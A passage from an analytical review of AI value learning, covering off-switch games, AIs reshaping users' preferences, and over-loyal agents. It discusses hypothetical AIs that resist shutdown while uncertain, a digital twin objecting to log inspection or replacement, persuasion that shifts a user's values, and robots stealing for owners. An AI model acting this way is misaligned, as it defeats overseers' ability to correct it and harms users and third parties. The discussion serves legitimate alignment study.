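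Coupling could also strengthen deference by making the AI's questions less disruptive. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, show that when communication carries a penalty, an AI that is certain of the human's preferences never defers, even to a perfectly rational human. In the ticket example, an AI that is 99% confident gains only 0.1 points by consulting a perfect judge, so asking isn't worthwhile if the interruption loses her more than that. A fast interface might reduce that loss to almost nothing.

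The link might also make her answers more reliable. If a clearer view of her options cut her error rate to 0.5%, the AI would keep waiting until its confidence reached 99.5%. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which an assistance-game AI shuts down whenever an attentive person would ask it to. These include that the AI knows everything the person observed, which a link could help with, and that she never asks for an unnecessary shutdown, which no interface can guarantee. Coupling preserves deference only if her reliability keeps pace with the AI's confidence. That seems unlikely over many years, because the AI can go on learning about her while an interface can improve her judgement only so much.

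### When the AI's model of the person is wrong

Some AIs lack useful uncertainty from the start. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned someone's tastes from 30 imperfect choices. Robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes deferred, but a robot that kept only its best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, never did.

Even an AI that tracks its uncertainty can be uncertain about the wrong things. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a robot can take a safe action worth 1 point or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants. In 10% of robots, a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot assigns +54 to the bad outcome instead of −50. The faulty robot still doesn't know what the human wants, but it rates the risky action higher in both cases, so nothing the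 human tells it can change its choice.

The sign error coincides with the −50 case 5% of the time, which lowers the human's result by 2.5 points on average. Since the payoff is never more than 2, no strategy gives the human a positive expected result. Adding an off switch doesn't help as long as the robot decides whether to obey it.

The off-switch theorem doesn't cover this robot, because the theorem assumes that the truth is among the possibilities the robot considers. Carey argues that meeting this assumption would require an AI that is uncertain about everything that could possibly matter, which would be computationally intractable. More data doesn't fix the error. If a brain decoder mistook the traveller's alarm for excitement, each recording of her alarm would make the agent more confident in the wrong itinerary.

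Carey also considers a robot hard-coded to shut down on command. The human can then earn 1 point from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, an average of 0.9. But the guarantee fails if the robot can act outside the switch's reach. Carey therefore recommends a small, separately verifiable shutdown module that works even when the rest of the system is badly wrong, and a value-learning system with no incentive to remove it.

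### Learning first and deciding alone

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that making an AI uncertain about what people want would fail to keep it deferring to them, even if it were programmed correctly. He argues that an AI has a reason to defer only while people know something it can't find out for itself.

Arbital explains the objection with an AI that thinks one of three goals is the right one. It starts pursuing the first, sees its programmers reach for the off switch, and concludes that the right goal must be the second or the third. Suppose it would score 100 by pursuing the right goal and 0 by pursuing the wrong one, so that guessing between the other two would score 50 on average. If people would score 60 by pursuing the right goal themselves, the AI should let them shut it down rather than guess. But it would score 100 if it stayed on and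 studied people until it knew which goal was right. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their model the human's decision about the switch is the only source of information, and that an AI with other sources might prefer to learn from those first. A link to the human's brain would be another source.

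Convincing the AI that it can't discover the right goal by observing people would not make it keep deferring to them, as Arbital explains. If people's behaviour carries no information about the right goal, the AI has no reason to think they would pursue it well, and so no reason to let them take over.

Stuart Russell, who helped develop the off-switch game, answers in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He says an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given the true goal a probability of zero. If the AI's final goal were 0.1% off, he says, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible benefit, probably far more than they could achieve alone. He adds that staying on to observe is itself an action, so the AI should ask permission for it unless it is certain that observing is harmless.

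Yudkowsky replies that the AI doesn't have to become certain. It stops investigating when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, then acts on the average of the remaining possibilities. He expects that average to be far from human values under any learning rule anyone currently knows how to write. A perfect rule would produce an AI that does what people want, but even that AI wouldn't let anyone edit the rule. *Astral Codex Ten* identifies the main disagreement as whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

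Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem suggests that an AI that starts by treating a dieter's cravings as her real values could watch her for decades without seeing anything that contradicts this. Giving the truth a small initial probability doesn't help if no observation can raise it. Russell's point about small errors is also less reassuring than it sounds, because even slightly confusing means with ends can produce a very bad policy. Russell could answer that people can supply good normative assumptions at the start, and today's language models do seem to have learned many of them. But the assumptions would have to be right before the AI lost its reason to accept corrections.

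### Making deference a goal of its own

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes deference a goal in itself instead of deriving it from the AI's uncertainty. His AI has five goals in strict order of priority: waiting for the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task well. The goals' weights are far enough apart that no success at the task can make up for a failure to wait. In the ticket example, this agent would wait even if it were 100% confident, no matter how often the traveller was wrong.

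Waiting loses her 0.4 points per ticket if the agent's 99% confidence is accurate and she errs 5% of the time. It gains her 2.5 points per ticket if the agent is right only 70% of the time. With these numbers, the fixed rule gains more than it loses on average if more than about one agent in seven is that overconfident. If a mistake could do much more harm than a bad ticket, a much smaller risk of overconfidence would justify the rule.

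Nayebi also proves that deference and benefit are logically independent. An AI can always defer and still do harm on average, for instance because the human approves harmful actions. To guarantee a benefit, he has to assume that the human is vigilant, meaning she switches the AI off whenever her information favours doing so. This is a strong assumption, since Shi and colleagues found that people correct an AI's errors less often when they have AI assistance. An alignment problem also remains, because training has to instil the five goals accurately. Nayebi's bound on the chance of failure grows with the errors in what the AI has learned.

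Other researchers propose giving the AI incomplete preferences, so that it sometimes ranks neither of two options above the other. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of the assistance game and argues that an AI needs both incomplete preferences and uncertainty. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that uses incomplete preferences without any uncertainty about goals. Thornley's agent would have no preference between running for a longer and a shorter time, so it would have no reason to prevent a shutdown.

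*The Veto Variable* also conjectures that AIs usually have settled rather than uncertain goals. If that is right, the incentive to defer in the off-switch game may be largely missing from real systems, even if the theorems hold. The paper acknowledges researcher Paul Christiano's rival view that training an AI to defer could make deference a stable disposition.

All these designs need an identifiable moment when the AI stops and the person decides. A cancel button provides one. In Musk's version of merging, the AI's proposals would feel like the traveller's own thoughts, so she might approve a plan without noticing that the AI had asked her.

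## How the AI changes the person it learns from

Even if the traveller notices the question and answers it herself, the agent may have influenced her answer, because for a year it has decided which trips she sees. Early on, it learned that she accepts package trips when she is tired. It then showed her more packages, described them warmly and left out the awkward itineraries with a stop in Los Angeles. By December she likes packages and finds stopovers a nuisance. The agent takes this as evidence of what she wants and books more packages, which strengthens her preference further.

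This can happen even if nobody intends it and the agent's estimate of her preferences is accurate every month. Checking the agent's predictions against her choices would then reveal nothing wrong.

### Which self should judge

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this loop a mathematical form. The person's reward function depends on her current "cognitive state" $\theta_t$, which covers her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each action $a_t$ by the AI affects both the state of the world $s$ and the person:

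$$(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim \mathcal{T}(\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

The woman can now score the same trip differently in December than she would have when she set out in January, and someone has to decide which score the AI should maximise.

Suppose an agent will book twelve trips for a traveller. At first, she gives a carefully planned trip 6 points and a package trip 3. But if the agent books three package trips in a row and praises them, her standards change, and from then on she gives package trips 9.

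| Who scores the trips | Twelve planned trips | Twelve packages, with persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| The traveller as she is on each trip | 72 | 90 |
| The traveller as she was at the start | 72 | 36 |
| The traveller as she is at the end | 72 | 108 |

If the agent maximises her satisfaction at the time of each trip, it will change her standards instead of meeting them, provided there are more than six trips. Over $n$ trips, planning earns $6n$ and persuasion earns $9 + 9(n-3)$, which is larger only when $n > 6$. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases where a person can change once and never change back. If the best long-run average satisfaction is higher after the change than without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about.

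Making the AI short-sighted is not a reliable fix. A system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait to get the immediate click, even though a system that looks further ahead may avoid it because it loses the reader's trust later.

Existing systems roughly match different rows of the table. Recommender systems count clicks as they happen, as in the first row. Chatbot training often asks people which answer they prefer after they have read both, which is closer to the last row. That row gives the AI the most freedom to persuade, because what the person wanted at the start doesn't count.

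Letting the initial self judge also has problems, though it looks safer. A therapy chatbot that learns what a patient approves of while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought may keep encouraging those patterns after he would have begun to question them. The initial self can even demand a change that the later self hates. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. An AI that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even though he is miserable.

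Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either allows undesirable influence or makes the AI too cautious to be much use. Their most careful proposal requires the AI to behave in a way that every self the person could become would find at least as good as its doing nothing. This protects the traveller from persuasion, but it also gives a veto to selves she would become only if the agent persuaded her. If the package-loving version of her would rather have no agent than one that plans trips carefully, the agent is not allowed to plan them, even though she isn't that person and may never become her.

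Neither more data about her nor the structure of the problem would settle whether the AI's influence is desirable. The analysis already assumes that the AI knows every reward function and how each one changes. In the paper's main example, an AI can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. He scores the first exposure at −100, but once he believes the theories, he scores each further exposure at +100. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same numbers, such as one in which Bob dreads his first swimming lesson but enjoys the later ones.

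An AI can also influence someone without gaining anything by it. Carroll and colleagues count as influence any departure from how the person would have developed if the AI had done nothing. Gwern's digital twin would only imitate its user, so it would have no score to raise by changing her. But it would train on her replies to its own drafts, and if a draft gave her an idea, the twin would learn that idea from her replies as if it had originally been hers.

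### Who sets the direction

*Constructive Alignment* accepts that an AI will shape what people want and treats alignment as steering that process. Besides asking whether the person endorses the end result, it proposes four constraints. The AI should limit conflict between her short-term wants and her longer-term goals, identity and values. It should avoid making her factual beliefs less accurate. It should keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants, and keep its influence on her within a set limit.

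The budget is the most concrete of these. Let $\pi$ be the AI's policy and $\pi_0$ a baseline policy for comparison. The influence at time $t$ is the distance between the preferences the person would be expected to have under each,

$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big),$$

and both its size at each step and its total over time must stay below set limits.

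Such a budget limits how far the AI moves someone but not in which direction. The traveller's agent could use all of it to make her fonder of a hotel chain that pays commission. The formula also compares averages, so it could show no influence from an AI that was equally likely to push her hard in either of two opposite directions.

The constraint on inner conflict has a similar gap. The dieter's craving conflicts with her ideal. An AI could reduce the conflict by helping her eat less, or by soothing her worries about her health until the ideal weakens. Carroll and colleagues describe almost exactly the second case, in which an assistant trained to maximise a woman's later satisfaction learns that calming her fears works better than nagging her about vegetables. *Constructive Alignment* favours revising the lesser goal so that it supports the deeper commitment, but the suggested measures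 of conflict would fall with either approach.

The direction therefore has to come from somewhere else, and the paper leaves the baseline, the limits and the measure of distance for others to choose. For a tutoring system, the right baseline might be what a human tutor would have done. For someone with an addiction, leaving her alone would be a poor baseline, because the path she is already on is harmful. The paper also separates the AI's actions from how it presents information and asks for input, which designers and institutions control. In a commercial product, the company would therefore make most of these choices unless the user or a regulator took them over, which seems strange for a method of learning what one person wants.

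### One conversation can move a person's judgement

The best evidence that chatbots change how people see themselves comes from research on flattery. In the version published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues report three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people described a quarrel from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with either a flattering model or one that could disagree with them.

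On a seven-point scale, the flattered group rated themselves about one point (25%) more in the right and were half a point (10%) less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger when participants imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel: their sense of being right was 43% higher in one experiment and 62% higher in another. Participants stated these views and intentions just after the conversation. The comparison is between two AIs, so some of the gap may come from the blunter model making people doubt themselves. Either way, the AI's manner changed the answer a value learner would have recorded.

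Cheng and colleagues set the flattering model in the live chats to endorse users' actions at the same rate as leading commercial systems, so the flattery did not need to be extreme to have an effect. Across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In an exploratory analysis in their earlier preprint, the flattering model was less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or that person's point of view. The flattery may therefore have worked partly by narrowing what people thought about.

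Simple warnings may not help much. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, telling people that advice came from an AI instead of a person made no significant difference to how right they felt they were or how willing they were to make up with the other person. A warm style made no significant difference either. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a human name or a friendly voice can lend an AI credibility it hasn't earned, which may still be true in general.

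People may also stop forming judgements of their own, which Shaw and Nave (2026) call cognitive surrender. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, they tested how readily this happens. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator, where the person hands over one well-defined step and stays in charge of the rest. Their 1,372 participants answered questions designed to have a tempting wrong answer. Some could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

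In the first experiment, people with a chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without one when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even after errors. Paying people for correct answers and giving feedback on each answer changed their overall performance, but their accuracy still depended on whether the chatbot was right. People who trusted AI more, scored lower on fluid intelligence, or enjoyed effortful thinking less were more likely to surrender their judgment to the chatbot.

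These questions had correct answers, unlike the traveller's choice between a package and a visit to her father. It is unclear whether people surrender to an AI's advice as easily when the question is about their own wishes. They may have stronger feelings to check the advice against, but nobody will tell them if their answer is wrong.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) bears more directly on preferences that people haven't formed yet. It reports that AI advice made people less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they were paid for accuracy. The study used questions that the AI nearly always got wrong, so the result may not apply to a more reliable adviser. But if the traveller is asked about a stopover she has never considered, "I don't know" may be the only true answer. If the agent's on-screen suggestion leads her to answer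 "no" instead, the agent stores a preference that it created.

Surrender could have longer-lasting effects too. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) finds that generative AI reduced the time students spent on maths problems and how much they learned, and attributes the loss to students surrendering the reasoning itself to the AI. It notes that calculators and spreadsheets made work much faster without a similar decline. Someone who lets an agent choose for her for years might likewise get less practice at finding out what she likes, though that is speculation.

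### Showing people a picture of their own values

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) studied how people respond to an AI's account of who they are. For about a month, 20 people in their twenties chatted with "Day", a companion built on Claude Sonnet 4, about work, food, friends and whatever else came up. They also filled in a standard 57-item questionnaire covering 19 values. An AI then predicted their answers from the chats, and in a long interview the participants compared its picture of them with their own.

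The AI's picture of the person was moderately accurate. On a six-point scale, the AI gave the same answer as the person 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. Two answers picked uniformly at random would be within one point 44% of the time. When participants compared unlabelled charts, 15 preferred the one based on their own answers and five preferred the AI's.

Some of those five had good reasons. One woman realised that she had misread several survey questions which the AI had interpreted correctly. Another thought that, as a Korean, she tended to choose middle answers, and that the AI had chosen bolder ones for her. The AI seems to have helped these people correct inaccurate reports of values they already had.

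Another participant's case is more troubling. He had rated the importance of his country's security 5 out of 6. The subject had never come up in the chats, and the AI wrongly took this to mean he didn't care about it. It gave him a 2 and explained in his voice that it wasn't something he really thought about. When he read this, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." The fluent explanation was enough to make him doubt his own answer, which Yun and colleagues regard as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement.

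He may have been right to doubt it. People do overstate what they care about, and he also wondered whether the AI had picked up what he believed or what he wanted to believe. It would have helped to ask him again a month later, without showing him the explanation. An AI that simply updated on his reaction would count that reaction as confirmation, even though the only new evidence was the effect of its own mistake.

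A later paper, *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026), reports that some participants found the AI's reasoning so persuasive that they revised their view of themselves on the spot. Both papers warn of "weaponized empathy", where the memory and personal knowledge that make an AI helpful become a means of persuasion. The study had 20 participants, recruited through the researchers' networks, so it can't show how common such revisions are. It does suggest that people are more easily persuaded by an AI's errors about them when the rest of its description is accurate. Thirteen participants left convinced that AI can understand human values.

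Experiments on digital platforms give a sense of scale but measure cruder effects. *Constructive Alignment* cites one in which Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users and shifted the emotions in their own posts by a tiny amount per person. A personal agent would reach fewer people but have far more information about each.

### When the AI can write to the brain

All of this influence works through words and choices that the person can at least notice, but a device that stimulates the brain would bypass both.

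Doctors already use such devices. In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon implants electrodes that deliver a current to a small region of the brain, most often to relieve the movement symptoms of Parkinson's disease. The current can also make patients depressed, or elated and impulsive, and adjusting it sometimes reverses the change. Some patients or their families say the patient is no longer quite the same person, while others say the treatment restored the patient's old self. Researchers disagree about how often such changes occur and how far the stimulation causes them, since the disease and changes in medication also affect personality.

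Even a rare case of this kind would make "which self should judge?" a concrete question. A patient might feel wonderful and spend his savings while the current is on, then be horrified when it is off. Each version of him may reject the other's judgment, and the machine's setting determines which version can be asked.

Because these treatments have a fixed purpose and a doctor in charge, we can learn little from them about an AI that adjusts stimulation by itself. Nobody can ethically test that on people, so MIT Media Lab's *Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* uses a language model in place of the person. A second system, the "AI-Symbiont", reads the model's internal activity and pushes it in chosen directions. Pushes that suited the task improved performance, but badly chosen ones reduced it by more.

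This is a reasonable warning, but it may apply more to trained networks than to brains. A network that already performs well has more room to get worse than to get better, so most changes will hurt its performance. The simulation also measures how well the model does a task, but the danger for value learning is that the person would come to want something else while still performing well.

Write access also spoils the evidence the AI learns from. In the earlier example, the traveller's alarm at a forty-minute connection raised the probability that they fear missed connections from one third to three fifths. With the same figures, an absence of alarm should lower the probability to one fifth.

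Now suppose the device has been calming her, so that alarm almost never appears whatever she fears. Her calm then carries no information about her fears, and the probability should stay at a third. If $w$ is what the device wrote and $n$ is what it then read, $n$ is useful evidence only to the extent that $P(n \mid \theta, w)$ still varies with $\theta$. An agent that left $w$ out of the calculation would conclude from the calm it had produced that she had probably stopped worrying, and would book tighter connections.

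A designer could include $w$, or leave the stimulation off for a while and measure again. That works if the effect wears off. If the effect lasts, the device has changed $\theta$, and the later measurement will accurately describe the person as changed.

Someone who doubted the brain signal could ordinarily check it against what she says, how she rates her trips, or whether she presses the off switch. But a device that altered her feelings about a trip could alter all of these together, because they come from the same brain. The remaining independent evidence is what she wrote before the device was active and the opinions of people who know her. This is a strong reason to keep reading brain activity separate from altering it, and to prefer devices that only read if the purpose is to learn what someone wants.

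### When a change is legitimate

People who live together constantly change each other, and most are glad of it. Tutors and therapists often work mainly to change the person they help. A defender of close coupling can fairly ask why an AI should meet a standard that no spouse, teacher or friend could meet. *Constructive Alignment* similarly treats influence on preferences as natural and expected. Carroll and colleagues add that people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which self, the one before or after the change, should judge the help.

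This reply refutes the idea that an AI should leave its user exactly as it found her, but it doesn't show that an AI's influence is like a friend's. If a friend talks the traveller out of seeing her father, the traveller may reproach the friend for years, and the traveller also has a sister who will argue the other side. Her agent can try many ways of wording the same suggestion and keep the ones that work, as Meta's Muse already does with its late-night nudges. The more closely she and the agent are coupled, the more competing views, such as her sister's, also reach her through the agent.

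One possible test of whether a change is legitimate is whether the person endorses it beforehand. If the dieter asks an AI to help her enjoy vegetables, the change easily passes. But people can't approve in advance of changes they can't imagine, so a strict version of the test would freeze everyone's tastes. The test works better for methods than for results. The traveller may have no idea what she will want next year, but she can say now that she doesn't want the agent to wait until she is tired, or to work on her feelings about her father. Carroll and colleagues' model has no direct way to express such wishes, because its reward functions score what happens in the world and not how a person changes. They list this as a limitation.

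Asking whether the person endorses a change afterwards handles growth better than asking beforehand, since someone may be grateful for a change she would have refused. But a person who has been thoroughly persuaded will also endorse the change, like Bob, who is happy as a conspiracy theorist. Requiring endorsement both before and after would exclude Bob's case, but it would also exclude the reluctant swimmer who now loves the water, unless he had agreed to the lessons.

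The ability to leave provides a test that relies less on what anybody says. If the traveller can switch the agent off for a month and book her own trips, she can find out whether she still likes packages. If the taste fades, the agent was keeping it up. *Constructive Alignment* cites a randomised experiment of roughly this kind, in which people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. The test is weaker when a taste persists, because a lasting change may be her own or may be damage that leaving doesn't undo. People may also not leave when they most need to. Cheng and colleagues' participants were more inclined to return to the model that flattered them.

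As a further check, the system could save a copy of the traveller's digital twin each January and use the old copies to evaluate what the agent is doing now. If last year's copy indicates that she would have objected strongly to this year's bookings, someone should look into how she changed. The old copy's response should prompt that review but not decide its outcome, because at sixteen she would probably have objected to much of the life she has since chosen.

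## When one person's goals become the AI's goals

An old copy of the traveller's digital twin can help show how far she has changed, but not whether an AI should have copied her goals at all. An AI over-identifies with a person when it takes her goals as its own too literally or too exclusively. It might want for itself what she wants for herself, adopt impulses and prejudices she would disown, or serve her perfectly at everyone else's expense.

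### Wanting coffee and fetching coffee

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn about a robot that watches a woman's mornings, learns that coffee matters, and adopts the goal of getting coffee for itself. This mistake is merely silly with coffee, but the same mistake about money, rest or safety would make the robot compete with her for them.

Her behaviour doesn't show which version of the goal is right. She is the only person the robot ever sees drinking coffee, so every morning's evidence fits "it is good when she has coffee", "it is good when I have coffee" and "it is good when someone has coffee". A robot with the last goal might spend her money on coffee for her neighbours.

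The assistance game avoids this by fixing the human's reward as the robot's objective in advance. As the robot becomes more confident that the human loves coffee, it becomes more inclined to bring her some. But the designers specified whose reward to maximise, and the robot didn't learn this by watching her. Specifying it is easy with one human and one robot, but harder in a house full of guests.

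A robot asked to fetch coffee can go too far. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Stuart Russell says that a request for coffee is a small part of a much larger set of preferences, so the robot shouldn't empty the person's bank account or walk 300 miles across a desert to get it. Likewise, a self-driving car taking someone to the airport should expect them to change their mind if a hospital calls to say that their child has been run over.

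A digital twin that learns by imitation has no fixed objective of this kind. It learns to say and do what she would, including saying "I". This is harmless for many errands. If the twin orders coffee to her address, as she would, she gets the coffee. But problems arise when the twin applies "I" to itself. For example, she hates interruptions, so it stops answering her questions. She would be furious if someone read her diary, so it objects when engineers inspect its logs.

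*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a forum post, argues that models trained only to predict human text already have a version of this problem. They imitate the survival instinct and self-interest of the people who wrote it, and each character they play acts as if it had its own life to protect. Further training on one woman's archive would presumably make the imitation more specific but no less self-interested.

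Designers could teach the twin that "I" in the archive means her and that the twin is a separate thing that acts for her. In Hao and Ho's experiment, teaching models what "I" refers to changed what they protected, which suggests this approach might have some effect. But the twin would no longer be a pure imitation, because it would have a fixed objective that somebody had to install, as in the assistance game.

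One way to test a twin would be to tell it that its user could save $50 a month by replacing it with a different model that would do the job equally well. In the twin's position, she would probably argue against being replaced, whereas a good agent would recommend the switch.

### Copying what the person would disown

An agent that never confuses itself with the human may still copy the wrong things from her. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a list of someone's preferences mixes her values with addictions, fads and social pressure. For example, putting her career ahead of relationships looks the same in the data whether she is ambitious or is doing what other people expect.

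An archive also mixes different periods of a person's life. Suppose the traveller sent 900,000 messages before she gave up drinking and 100,000 afterwards. A twin that gives them equal weight learns nine-tenths of what it knows about her from years she would rather forget. Russell (2022) asks in *If We Succeed* whether a machine should help the person as she is in 2022, as she will be in 2035, or some average of the two. Gwern's continual training would favour the recent messages, which is an improvement as long as she hasn't just started drinking again.

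A literal agent does what the person would do now, while an idealising agent does what she would want if she were better informed and thinking clearly.

| What the traveller does | Literal agent | Idealising agent |
|---|---|---|
| Turns down tenants with foreign names when letting her flat, without noticing | Turns them down too | Goes by income and references |
| Cancels the visit to her father while severely depressed | Cancels it | Keeps the booking, or asks again when she is better |
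| Promises half her savings to a church she has just joined | Sends the money | Blocks the payment if it thinks a better-informed woman would not have joined |

In the first two cases the literal agent looks bad because it repeats her errors faster and more consistently than she could. If she ran a letting agency, it might reject thousands of people before she noticed the pattern. In the church case the idealising agent is the alarming one. If she objects, it can answer that a wiser version of her would agree with it, and she can't prove otherwise. Her objections then no longer count as corrections, although letting her correct the AI was one of the main reasons for coupling it to her.

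Economists and philosophers have tried to say which preferences should count. Some leave out choices made under conditions such as addiction, and others "launder" preferences to remove biases. Edelman and colleagues object that the most important judgements in these methods, such as what counts as full information, can't be derived from the preferences themselves. It isn't clear whether a woman would have to spend a year in the church to be fully informed, and the answer might depend on whether she did, so deciding this requires another normative assumption.

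The best-known version for humanity as a whole is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. An AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, and it would act on the wishes that converged. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* questions whether anyone can tell if the process would converge, or on what. It also says that Yudkowsky apparently considered the idea obsolete almost as soon as he published it in 2004.

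A compromise is for the agent to idealise her wishes only in steps she can check. The agent could show her the rejection rates for different groups of applicants and ask whether she wants to continue. It could hold a large payment for a week, or follow instructions she wrote while she was well, as some psychiatric patients already ask their doctors to do. Each decision would then be one she actually made, rather than one attributed to an idealised version of her. She may still see the rejection rates and tell the agent to carry on. The agent would then know exactly what she wants, and the remaining problem would be how acting on her wishes affects other people.

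### The perfectly loyal machine

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell imagines a woman, Harriet, who owns a robot, Robbie. The economist Robin Hanson quotes the argument at length in his review, *Russell's Human Compatible*. If Robbie attends only to Harriet's preferences and Harriet cares nothing for other people, he may steal from their bank accounts on her behalf. Making Harriet liable would only ensure that he stole undetectably. Even if his crimes could be prevented, Robbie would find countless legal ways to benefit her at other people's expense, such as cutting in line at the checkout. People don't exploit most such loopholes, partly because they understand the principles behind the rules and partly because they lack the ingenuity to get around them.

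The problem can arise without indifference like Harriet's, because loyal agents can make each other's owners worse off even when both owners are decent people who only asked for a good deal. Suppose the traveller and a stranger need the same route in the same week. Each agent can book one seat, or it can hold ten refundable seats, keep the cheapest and cancel the others at the last minute. The airline's terms allow this. If only one agent holds ten seats, its owner gets a bargain and the other owner pays more. If both do, the flights look full and the airline raises its prices. The points below are for the traveller first and the stranger second.

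| | His agent books one seat | His agent holds ten |
|---|---|---|
| Her agent books one seat | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Her agent holds ten | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever his agent does, hers earns her one more point by holding ten seats, and the same is true for his. Two perfectly loyal agents therefore leave each owner with 1 point when they could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Better knowledge of either owner's wishes wouldn't help, because each agent already knows what its owner wants and pursues it correctly.

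It would help if the agents gave some weight to other people's interests. Suppose each agent maximises its owner's points plus $w$ times the other person's. If the other agent books one seat, booking one seat is worth $3 + 3w$ and holding ten is worth 4. If the other agent holds ten, booking one is worth $4w$ and holding ten is worth $1 + w$. In both cases the agent should book one seat when $w$ is more than a third.

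Russell expects some compromise of this kind, since nobody would buy a robot that cared equally about everyone. He suggests that Robbie's loyalty to Harriet might depend on how much she paid for him, and that society might have to compensate her when it wants Robbie to help others. Tying loyalty to price seems hard to defend, because a rich owner's convenience would count for more than a poor stranger's.

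Hanson makes a different objection, that any extra weight on Harriet could still lead Robbie to steal for her. With $w = 0.5$, for example, an agent would stop hoarding seats, but it would still move $100 from a stranger's account to its owner's, because it would count the owner's gain as 100 and the stranger's loss as only 50. Only equal weights rule out theft, but nobody would buy an agent that weighted everyone equally. A commenter on the review suggests solving this by treating harming people differently from failing to help them. Robbie could then favour Harriet when he gives things away and still refuse to take anything from anyone else.

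Hanson himself thinks the problem is exaggerated because Russell imagines that only Harriet has an advanced robot. If nearly everyone has one, the robots will watch one another and coordinate to discourage cheating, and society will be no worse off than with clever human servants. This can work when agents meet repeatedly. In the flight example, suppose that an agent which hoards once can never again get the other agent's cooperation, and that the two meet again with probability $\delta$ after each trip. Booking one seat then pays if

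$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 4 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which is true when $\delta$ is at least a third. Neighbours might pass that test, but two strangers on one flight would not, unless the agents shared reliable records of who had hoarded. The agents also have to regard the behaviour as cheating. When something is legal and profitable, other agents may well copy it instead of punishing it.

### How loyal agents are today

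Most recent experiments treat loyalty as something agents lack. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026), the agent acts for one person, the principal, while talking to someone whose interests may conflict with the principal's. In one example, it is selling a used car for a woman who wants $15,000 and has told it not to reveal that she would accept $12,000. A disloyal agent reveals this when the buyer asks for her lowest price.

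Of the 13 models Li and Shi tested, nine failed their principal in less than 20% of cases. Three failed in 54% to 75% of cases, mostly by refusing the principal's own reasonable requests, such as to summarize her notes. With both prompting and training, whatever made a model leak less also made it refuse more.

The benchmark has a category for protecting third parties, but it covers only confidentiality, for example when someone asks who else saw an incident. None of its categories covers lying to the buyer about the brakes. *Loyal Agents* (2026) has a similar emphasis. Its main prompt lists five questions for the agent to consider, including what the user wants, which information may be an attempt to influence the decision, and what would best advance the user's long-term interests. None of the five is about whether anyone else might get hurt. This focus on the user makes sense as a correction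 for agents that try to please whoever is talking to them, but an agent could score well on both tests and still behave like Robbie.

*Social Priors* (2026) measures the balance more directly by making models choose between tasks that benefit different parties. The original model preferred helping the user to helping a third party by 1.57 units, which in the researchers' statistical model means choosing the user's task about 83% of the time when the tasks are otherwise equal. In a version the researchers label antisocial, the gap shrank to 0.15, or about 54%, but this version also placed less value on helping anyone. A small gap between the user and everyone else may therefore reflect indifference to both, so a test for over-identification has to measure how much the AI cares about other people as well as how much it favours its owner.

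These agents work from a briefing or from general habits, not from a detailed model of one person. A twin could be kinder or more selfish than a generic agent. Park and colleagues' interview-based twins played too selfishly in games for money, which is a reason to worry that a twin might cheat strangers for an owner who would never do it herself. An experimenter could make twins of generous and selfish people, have the twins divide real money between their owners and strangers, and compare the twins' choices with the owners' own. This would show how much of the selfishness came from the owner and how much from the model.

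### When the owner runs a company or a country

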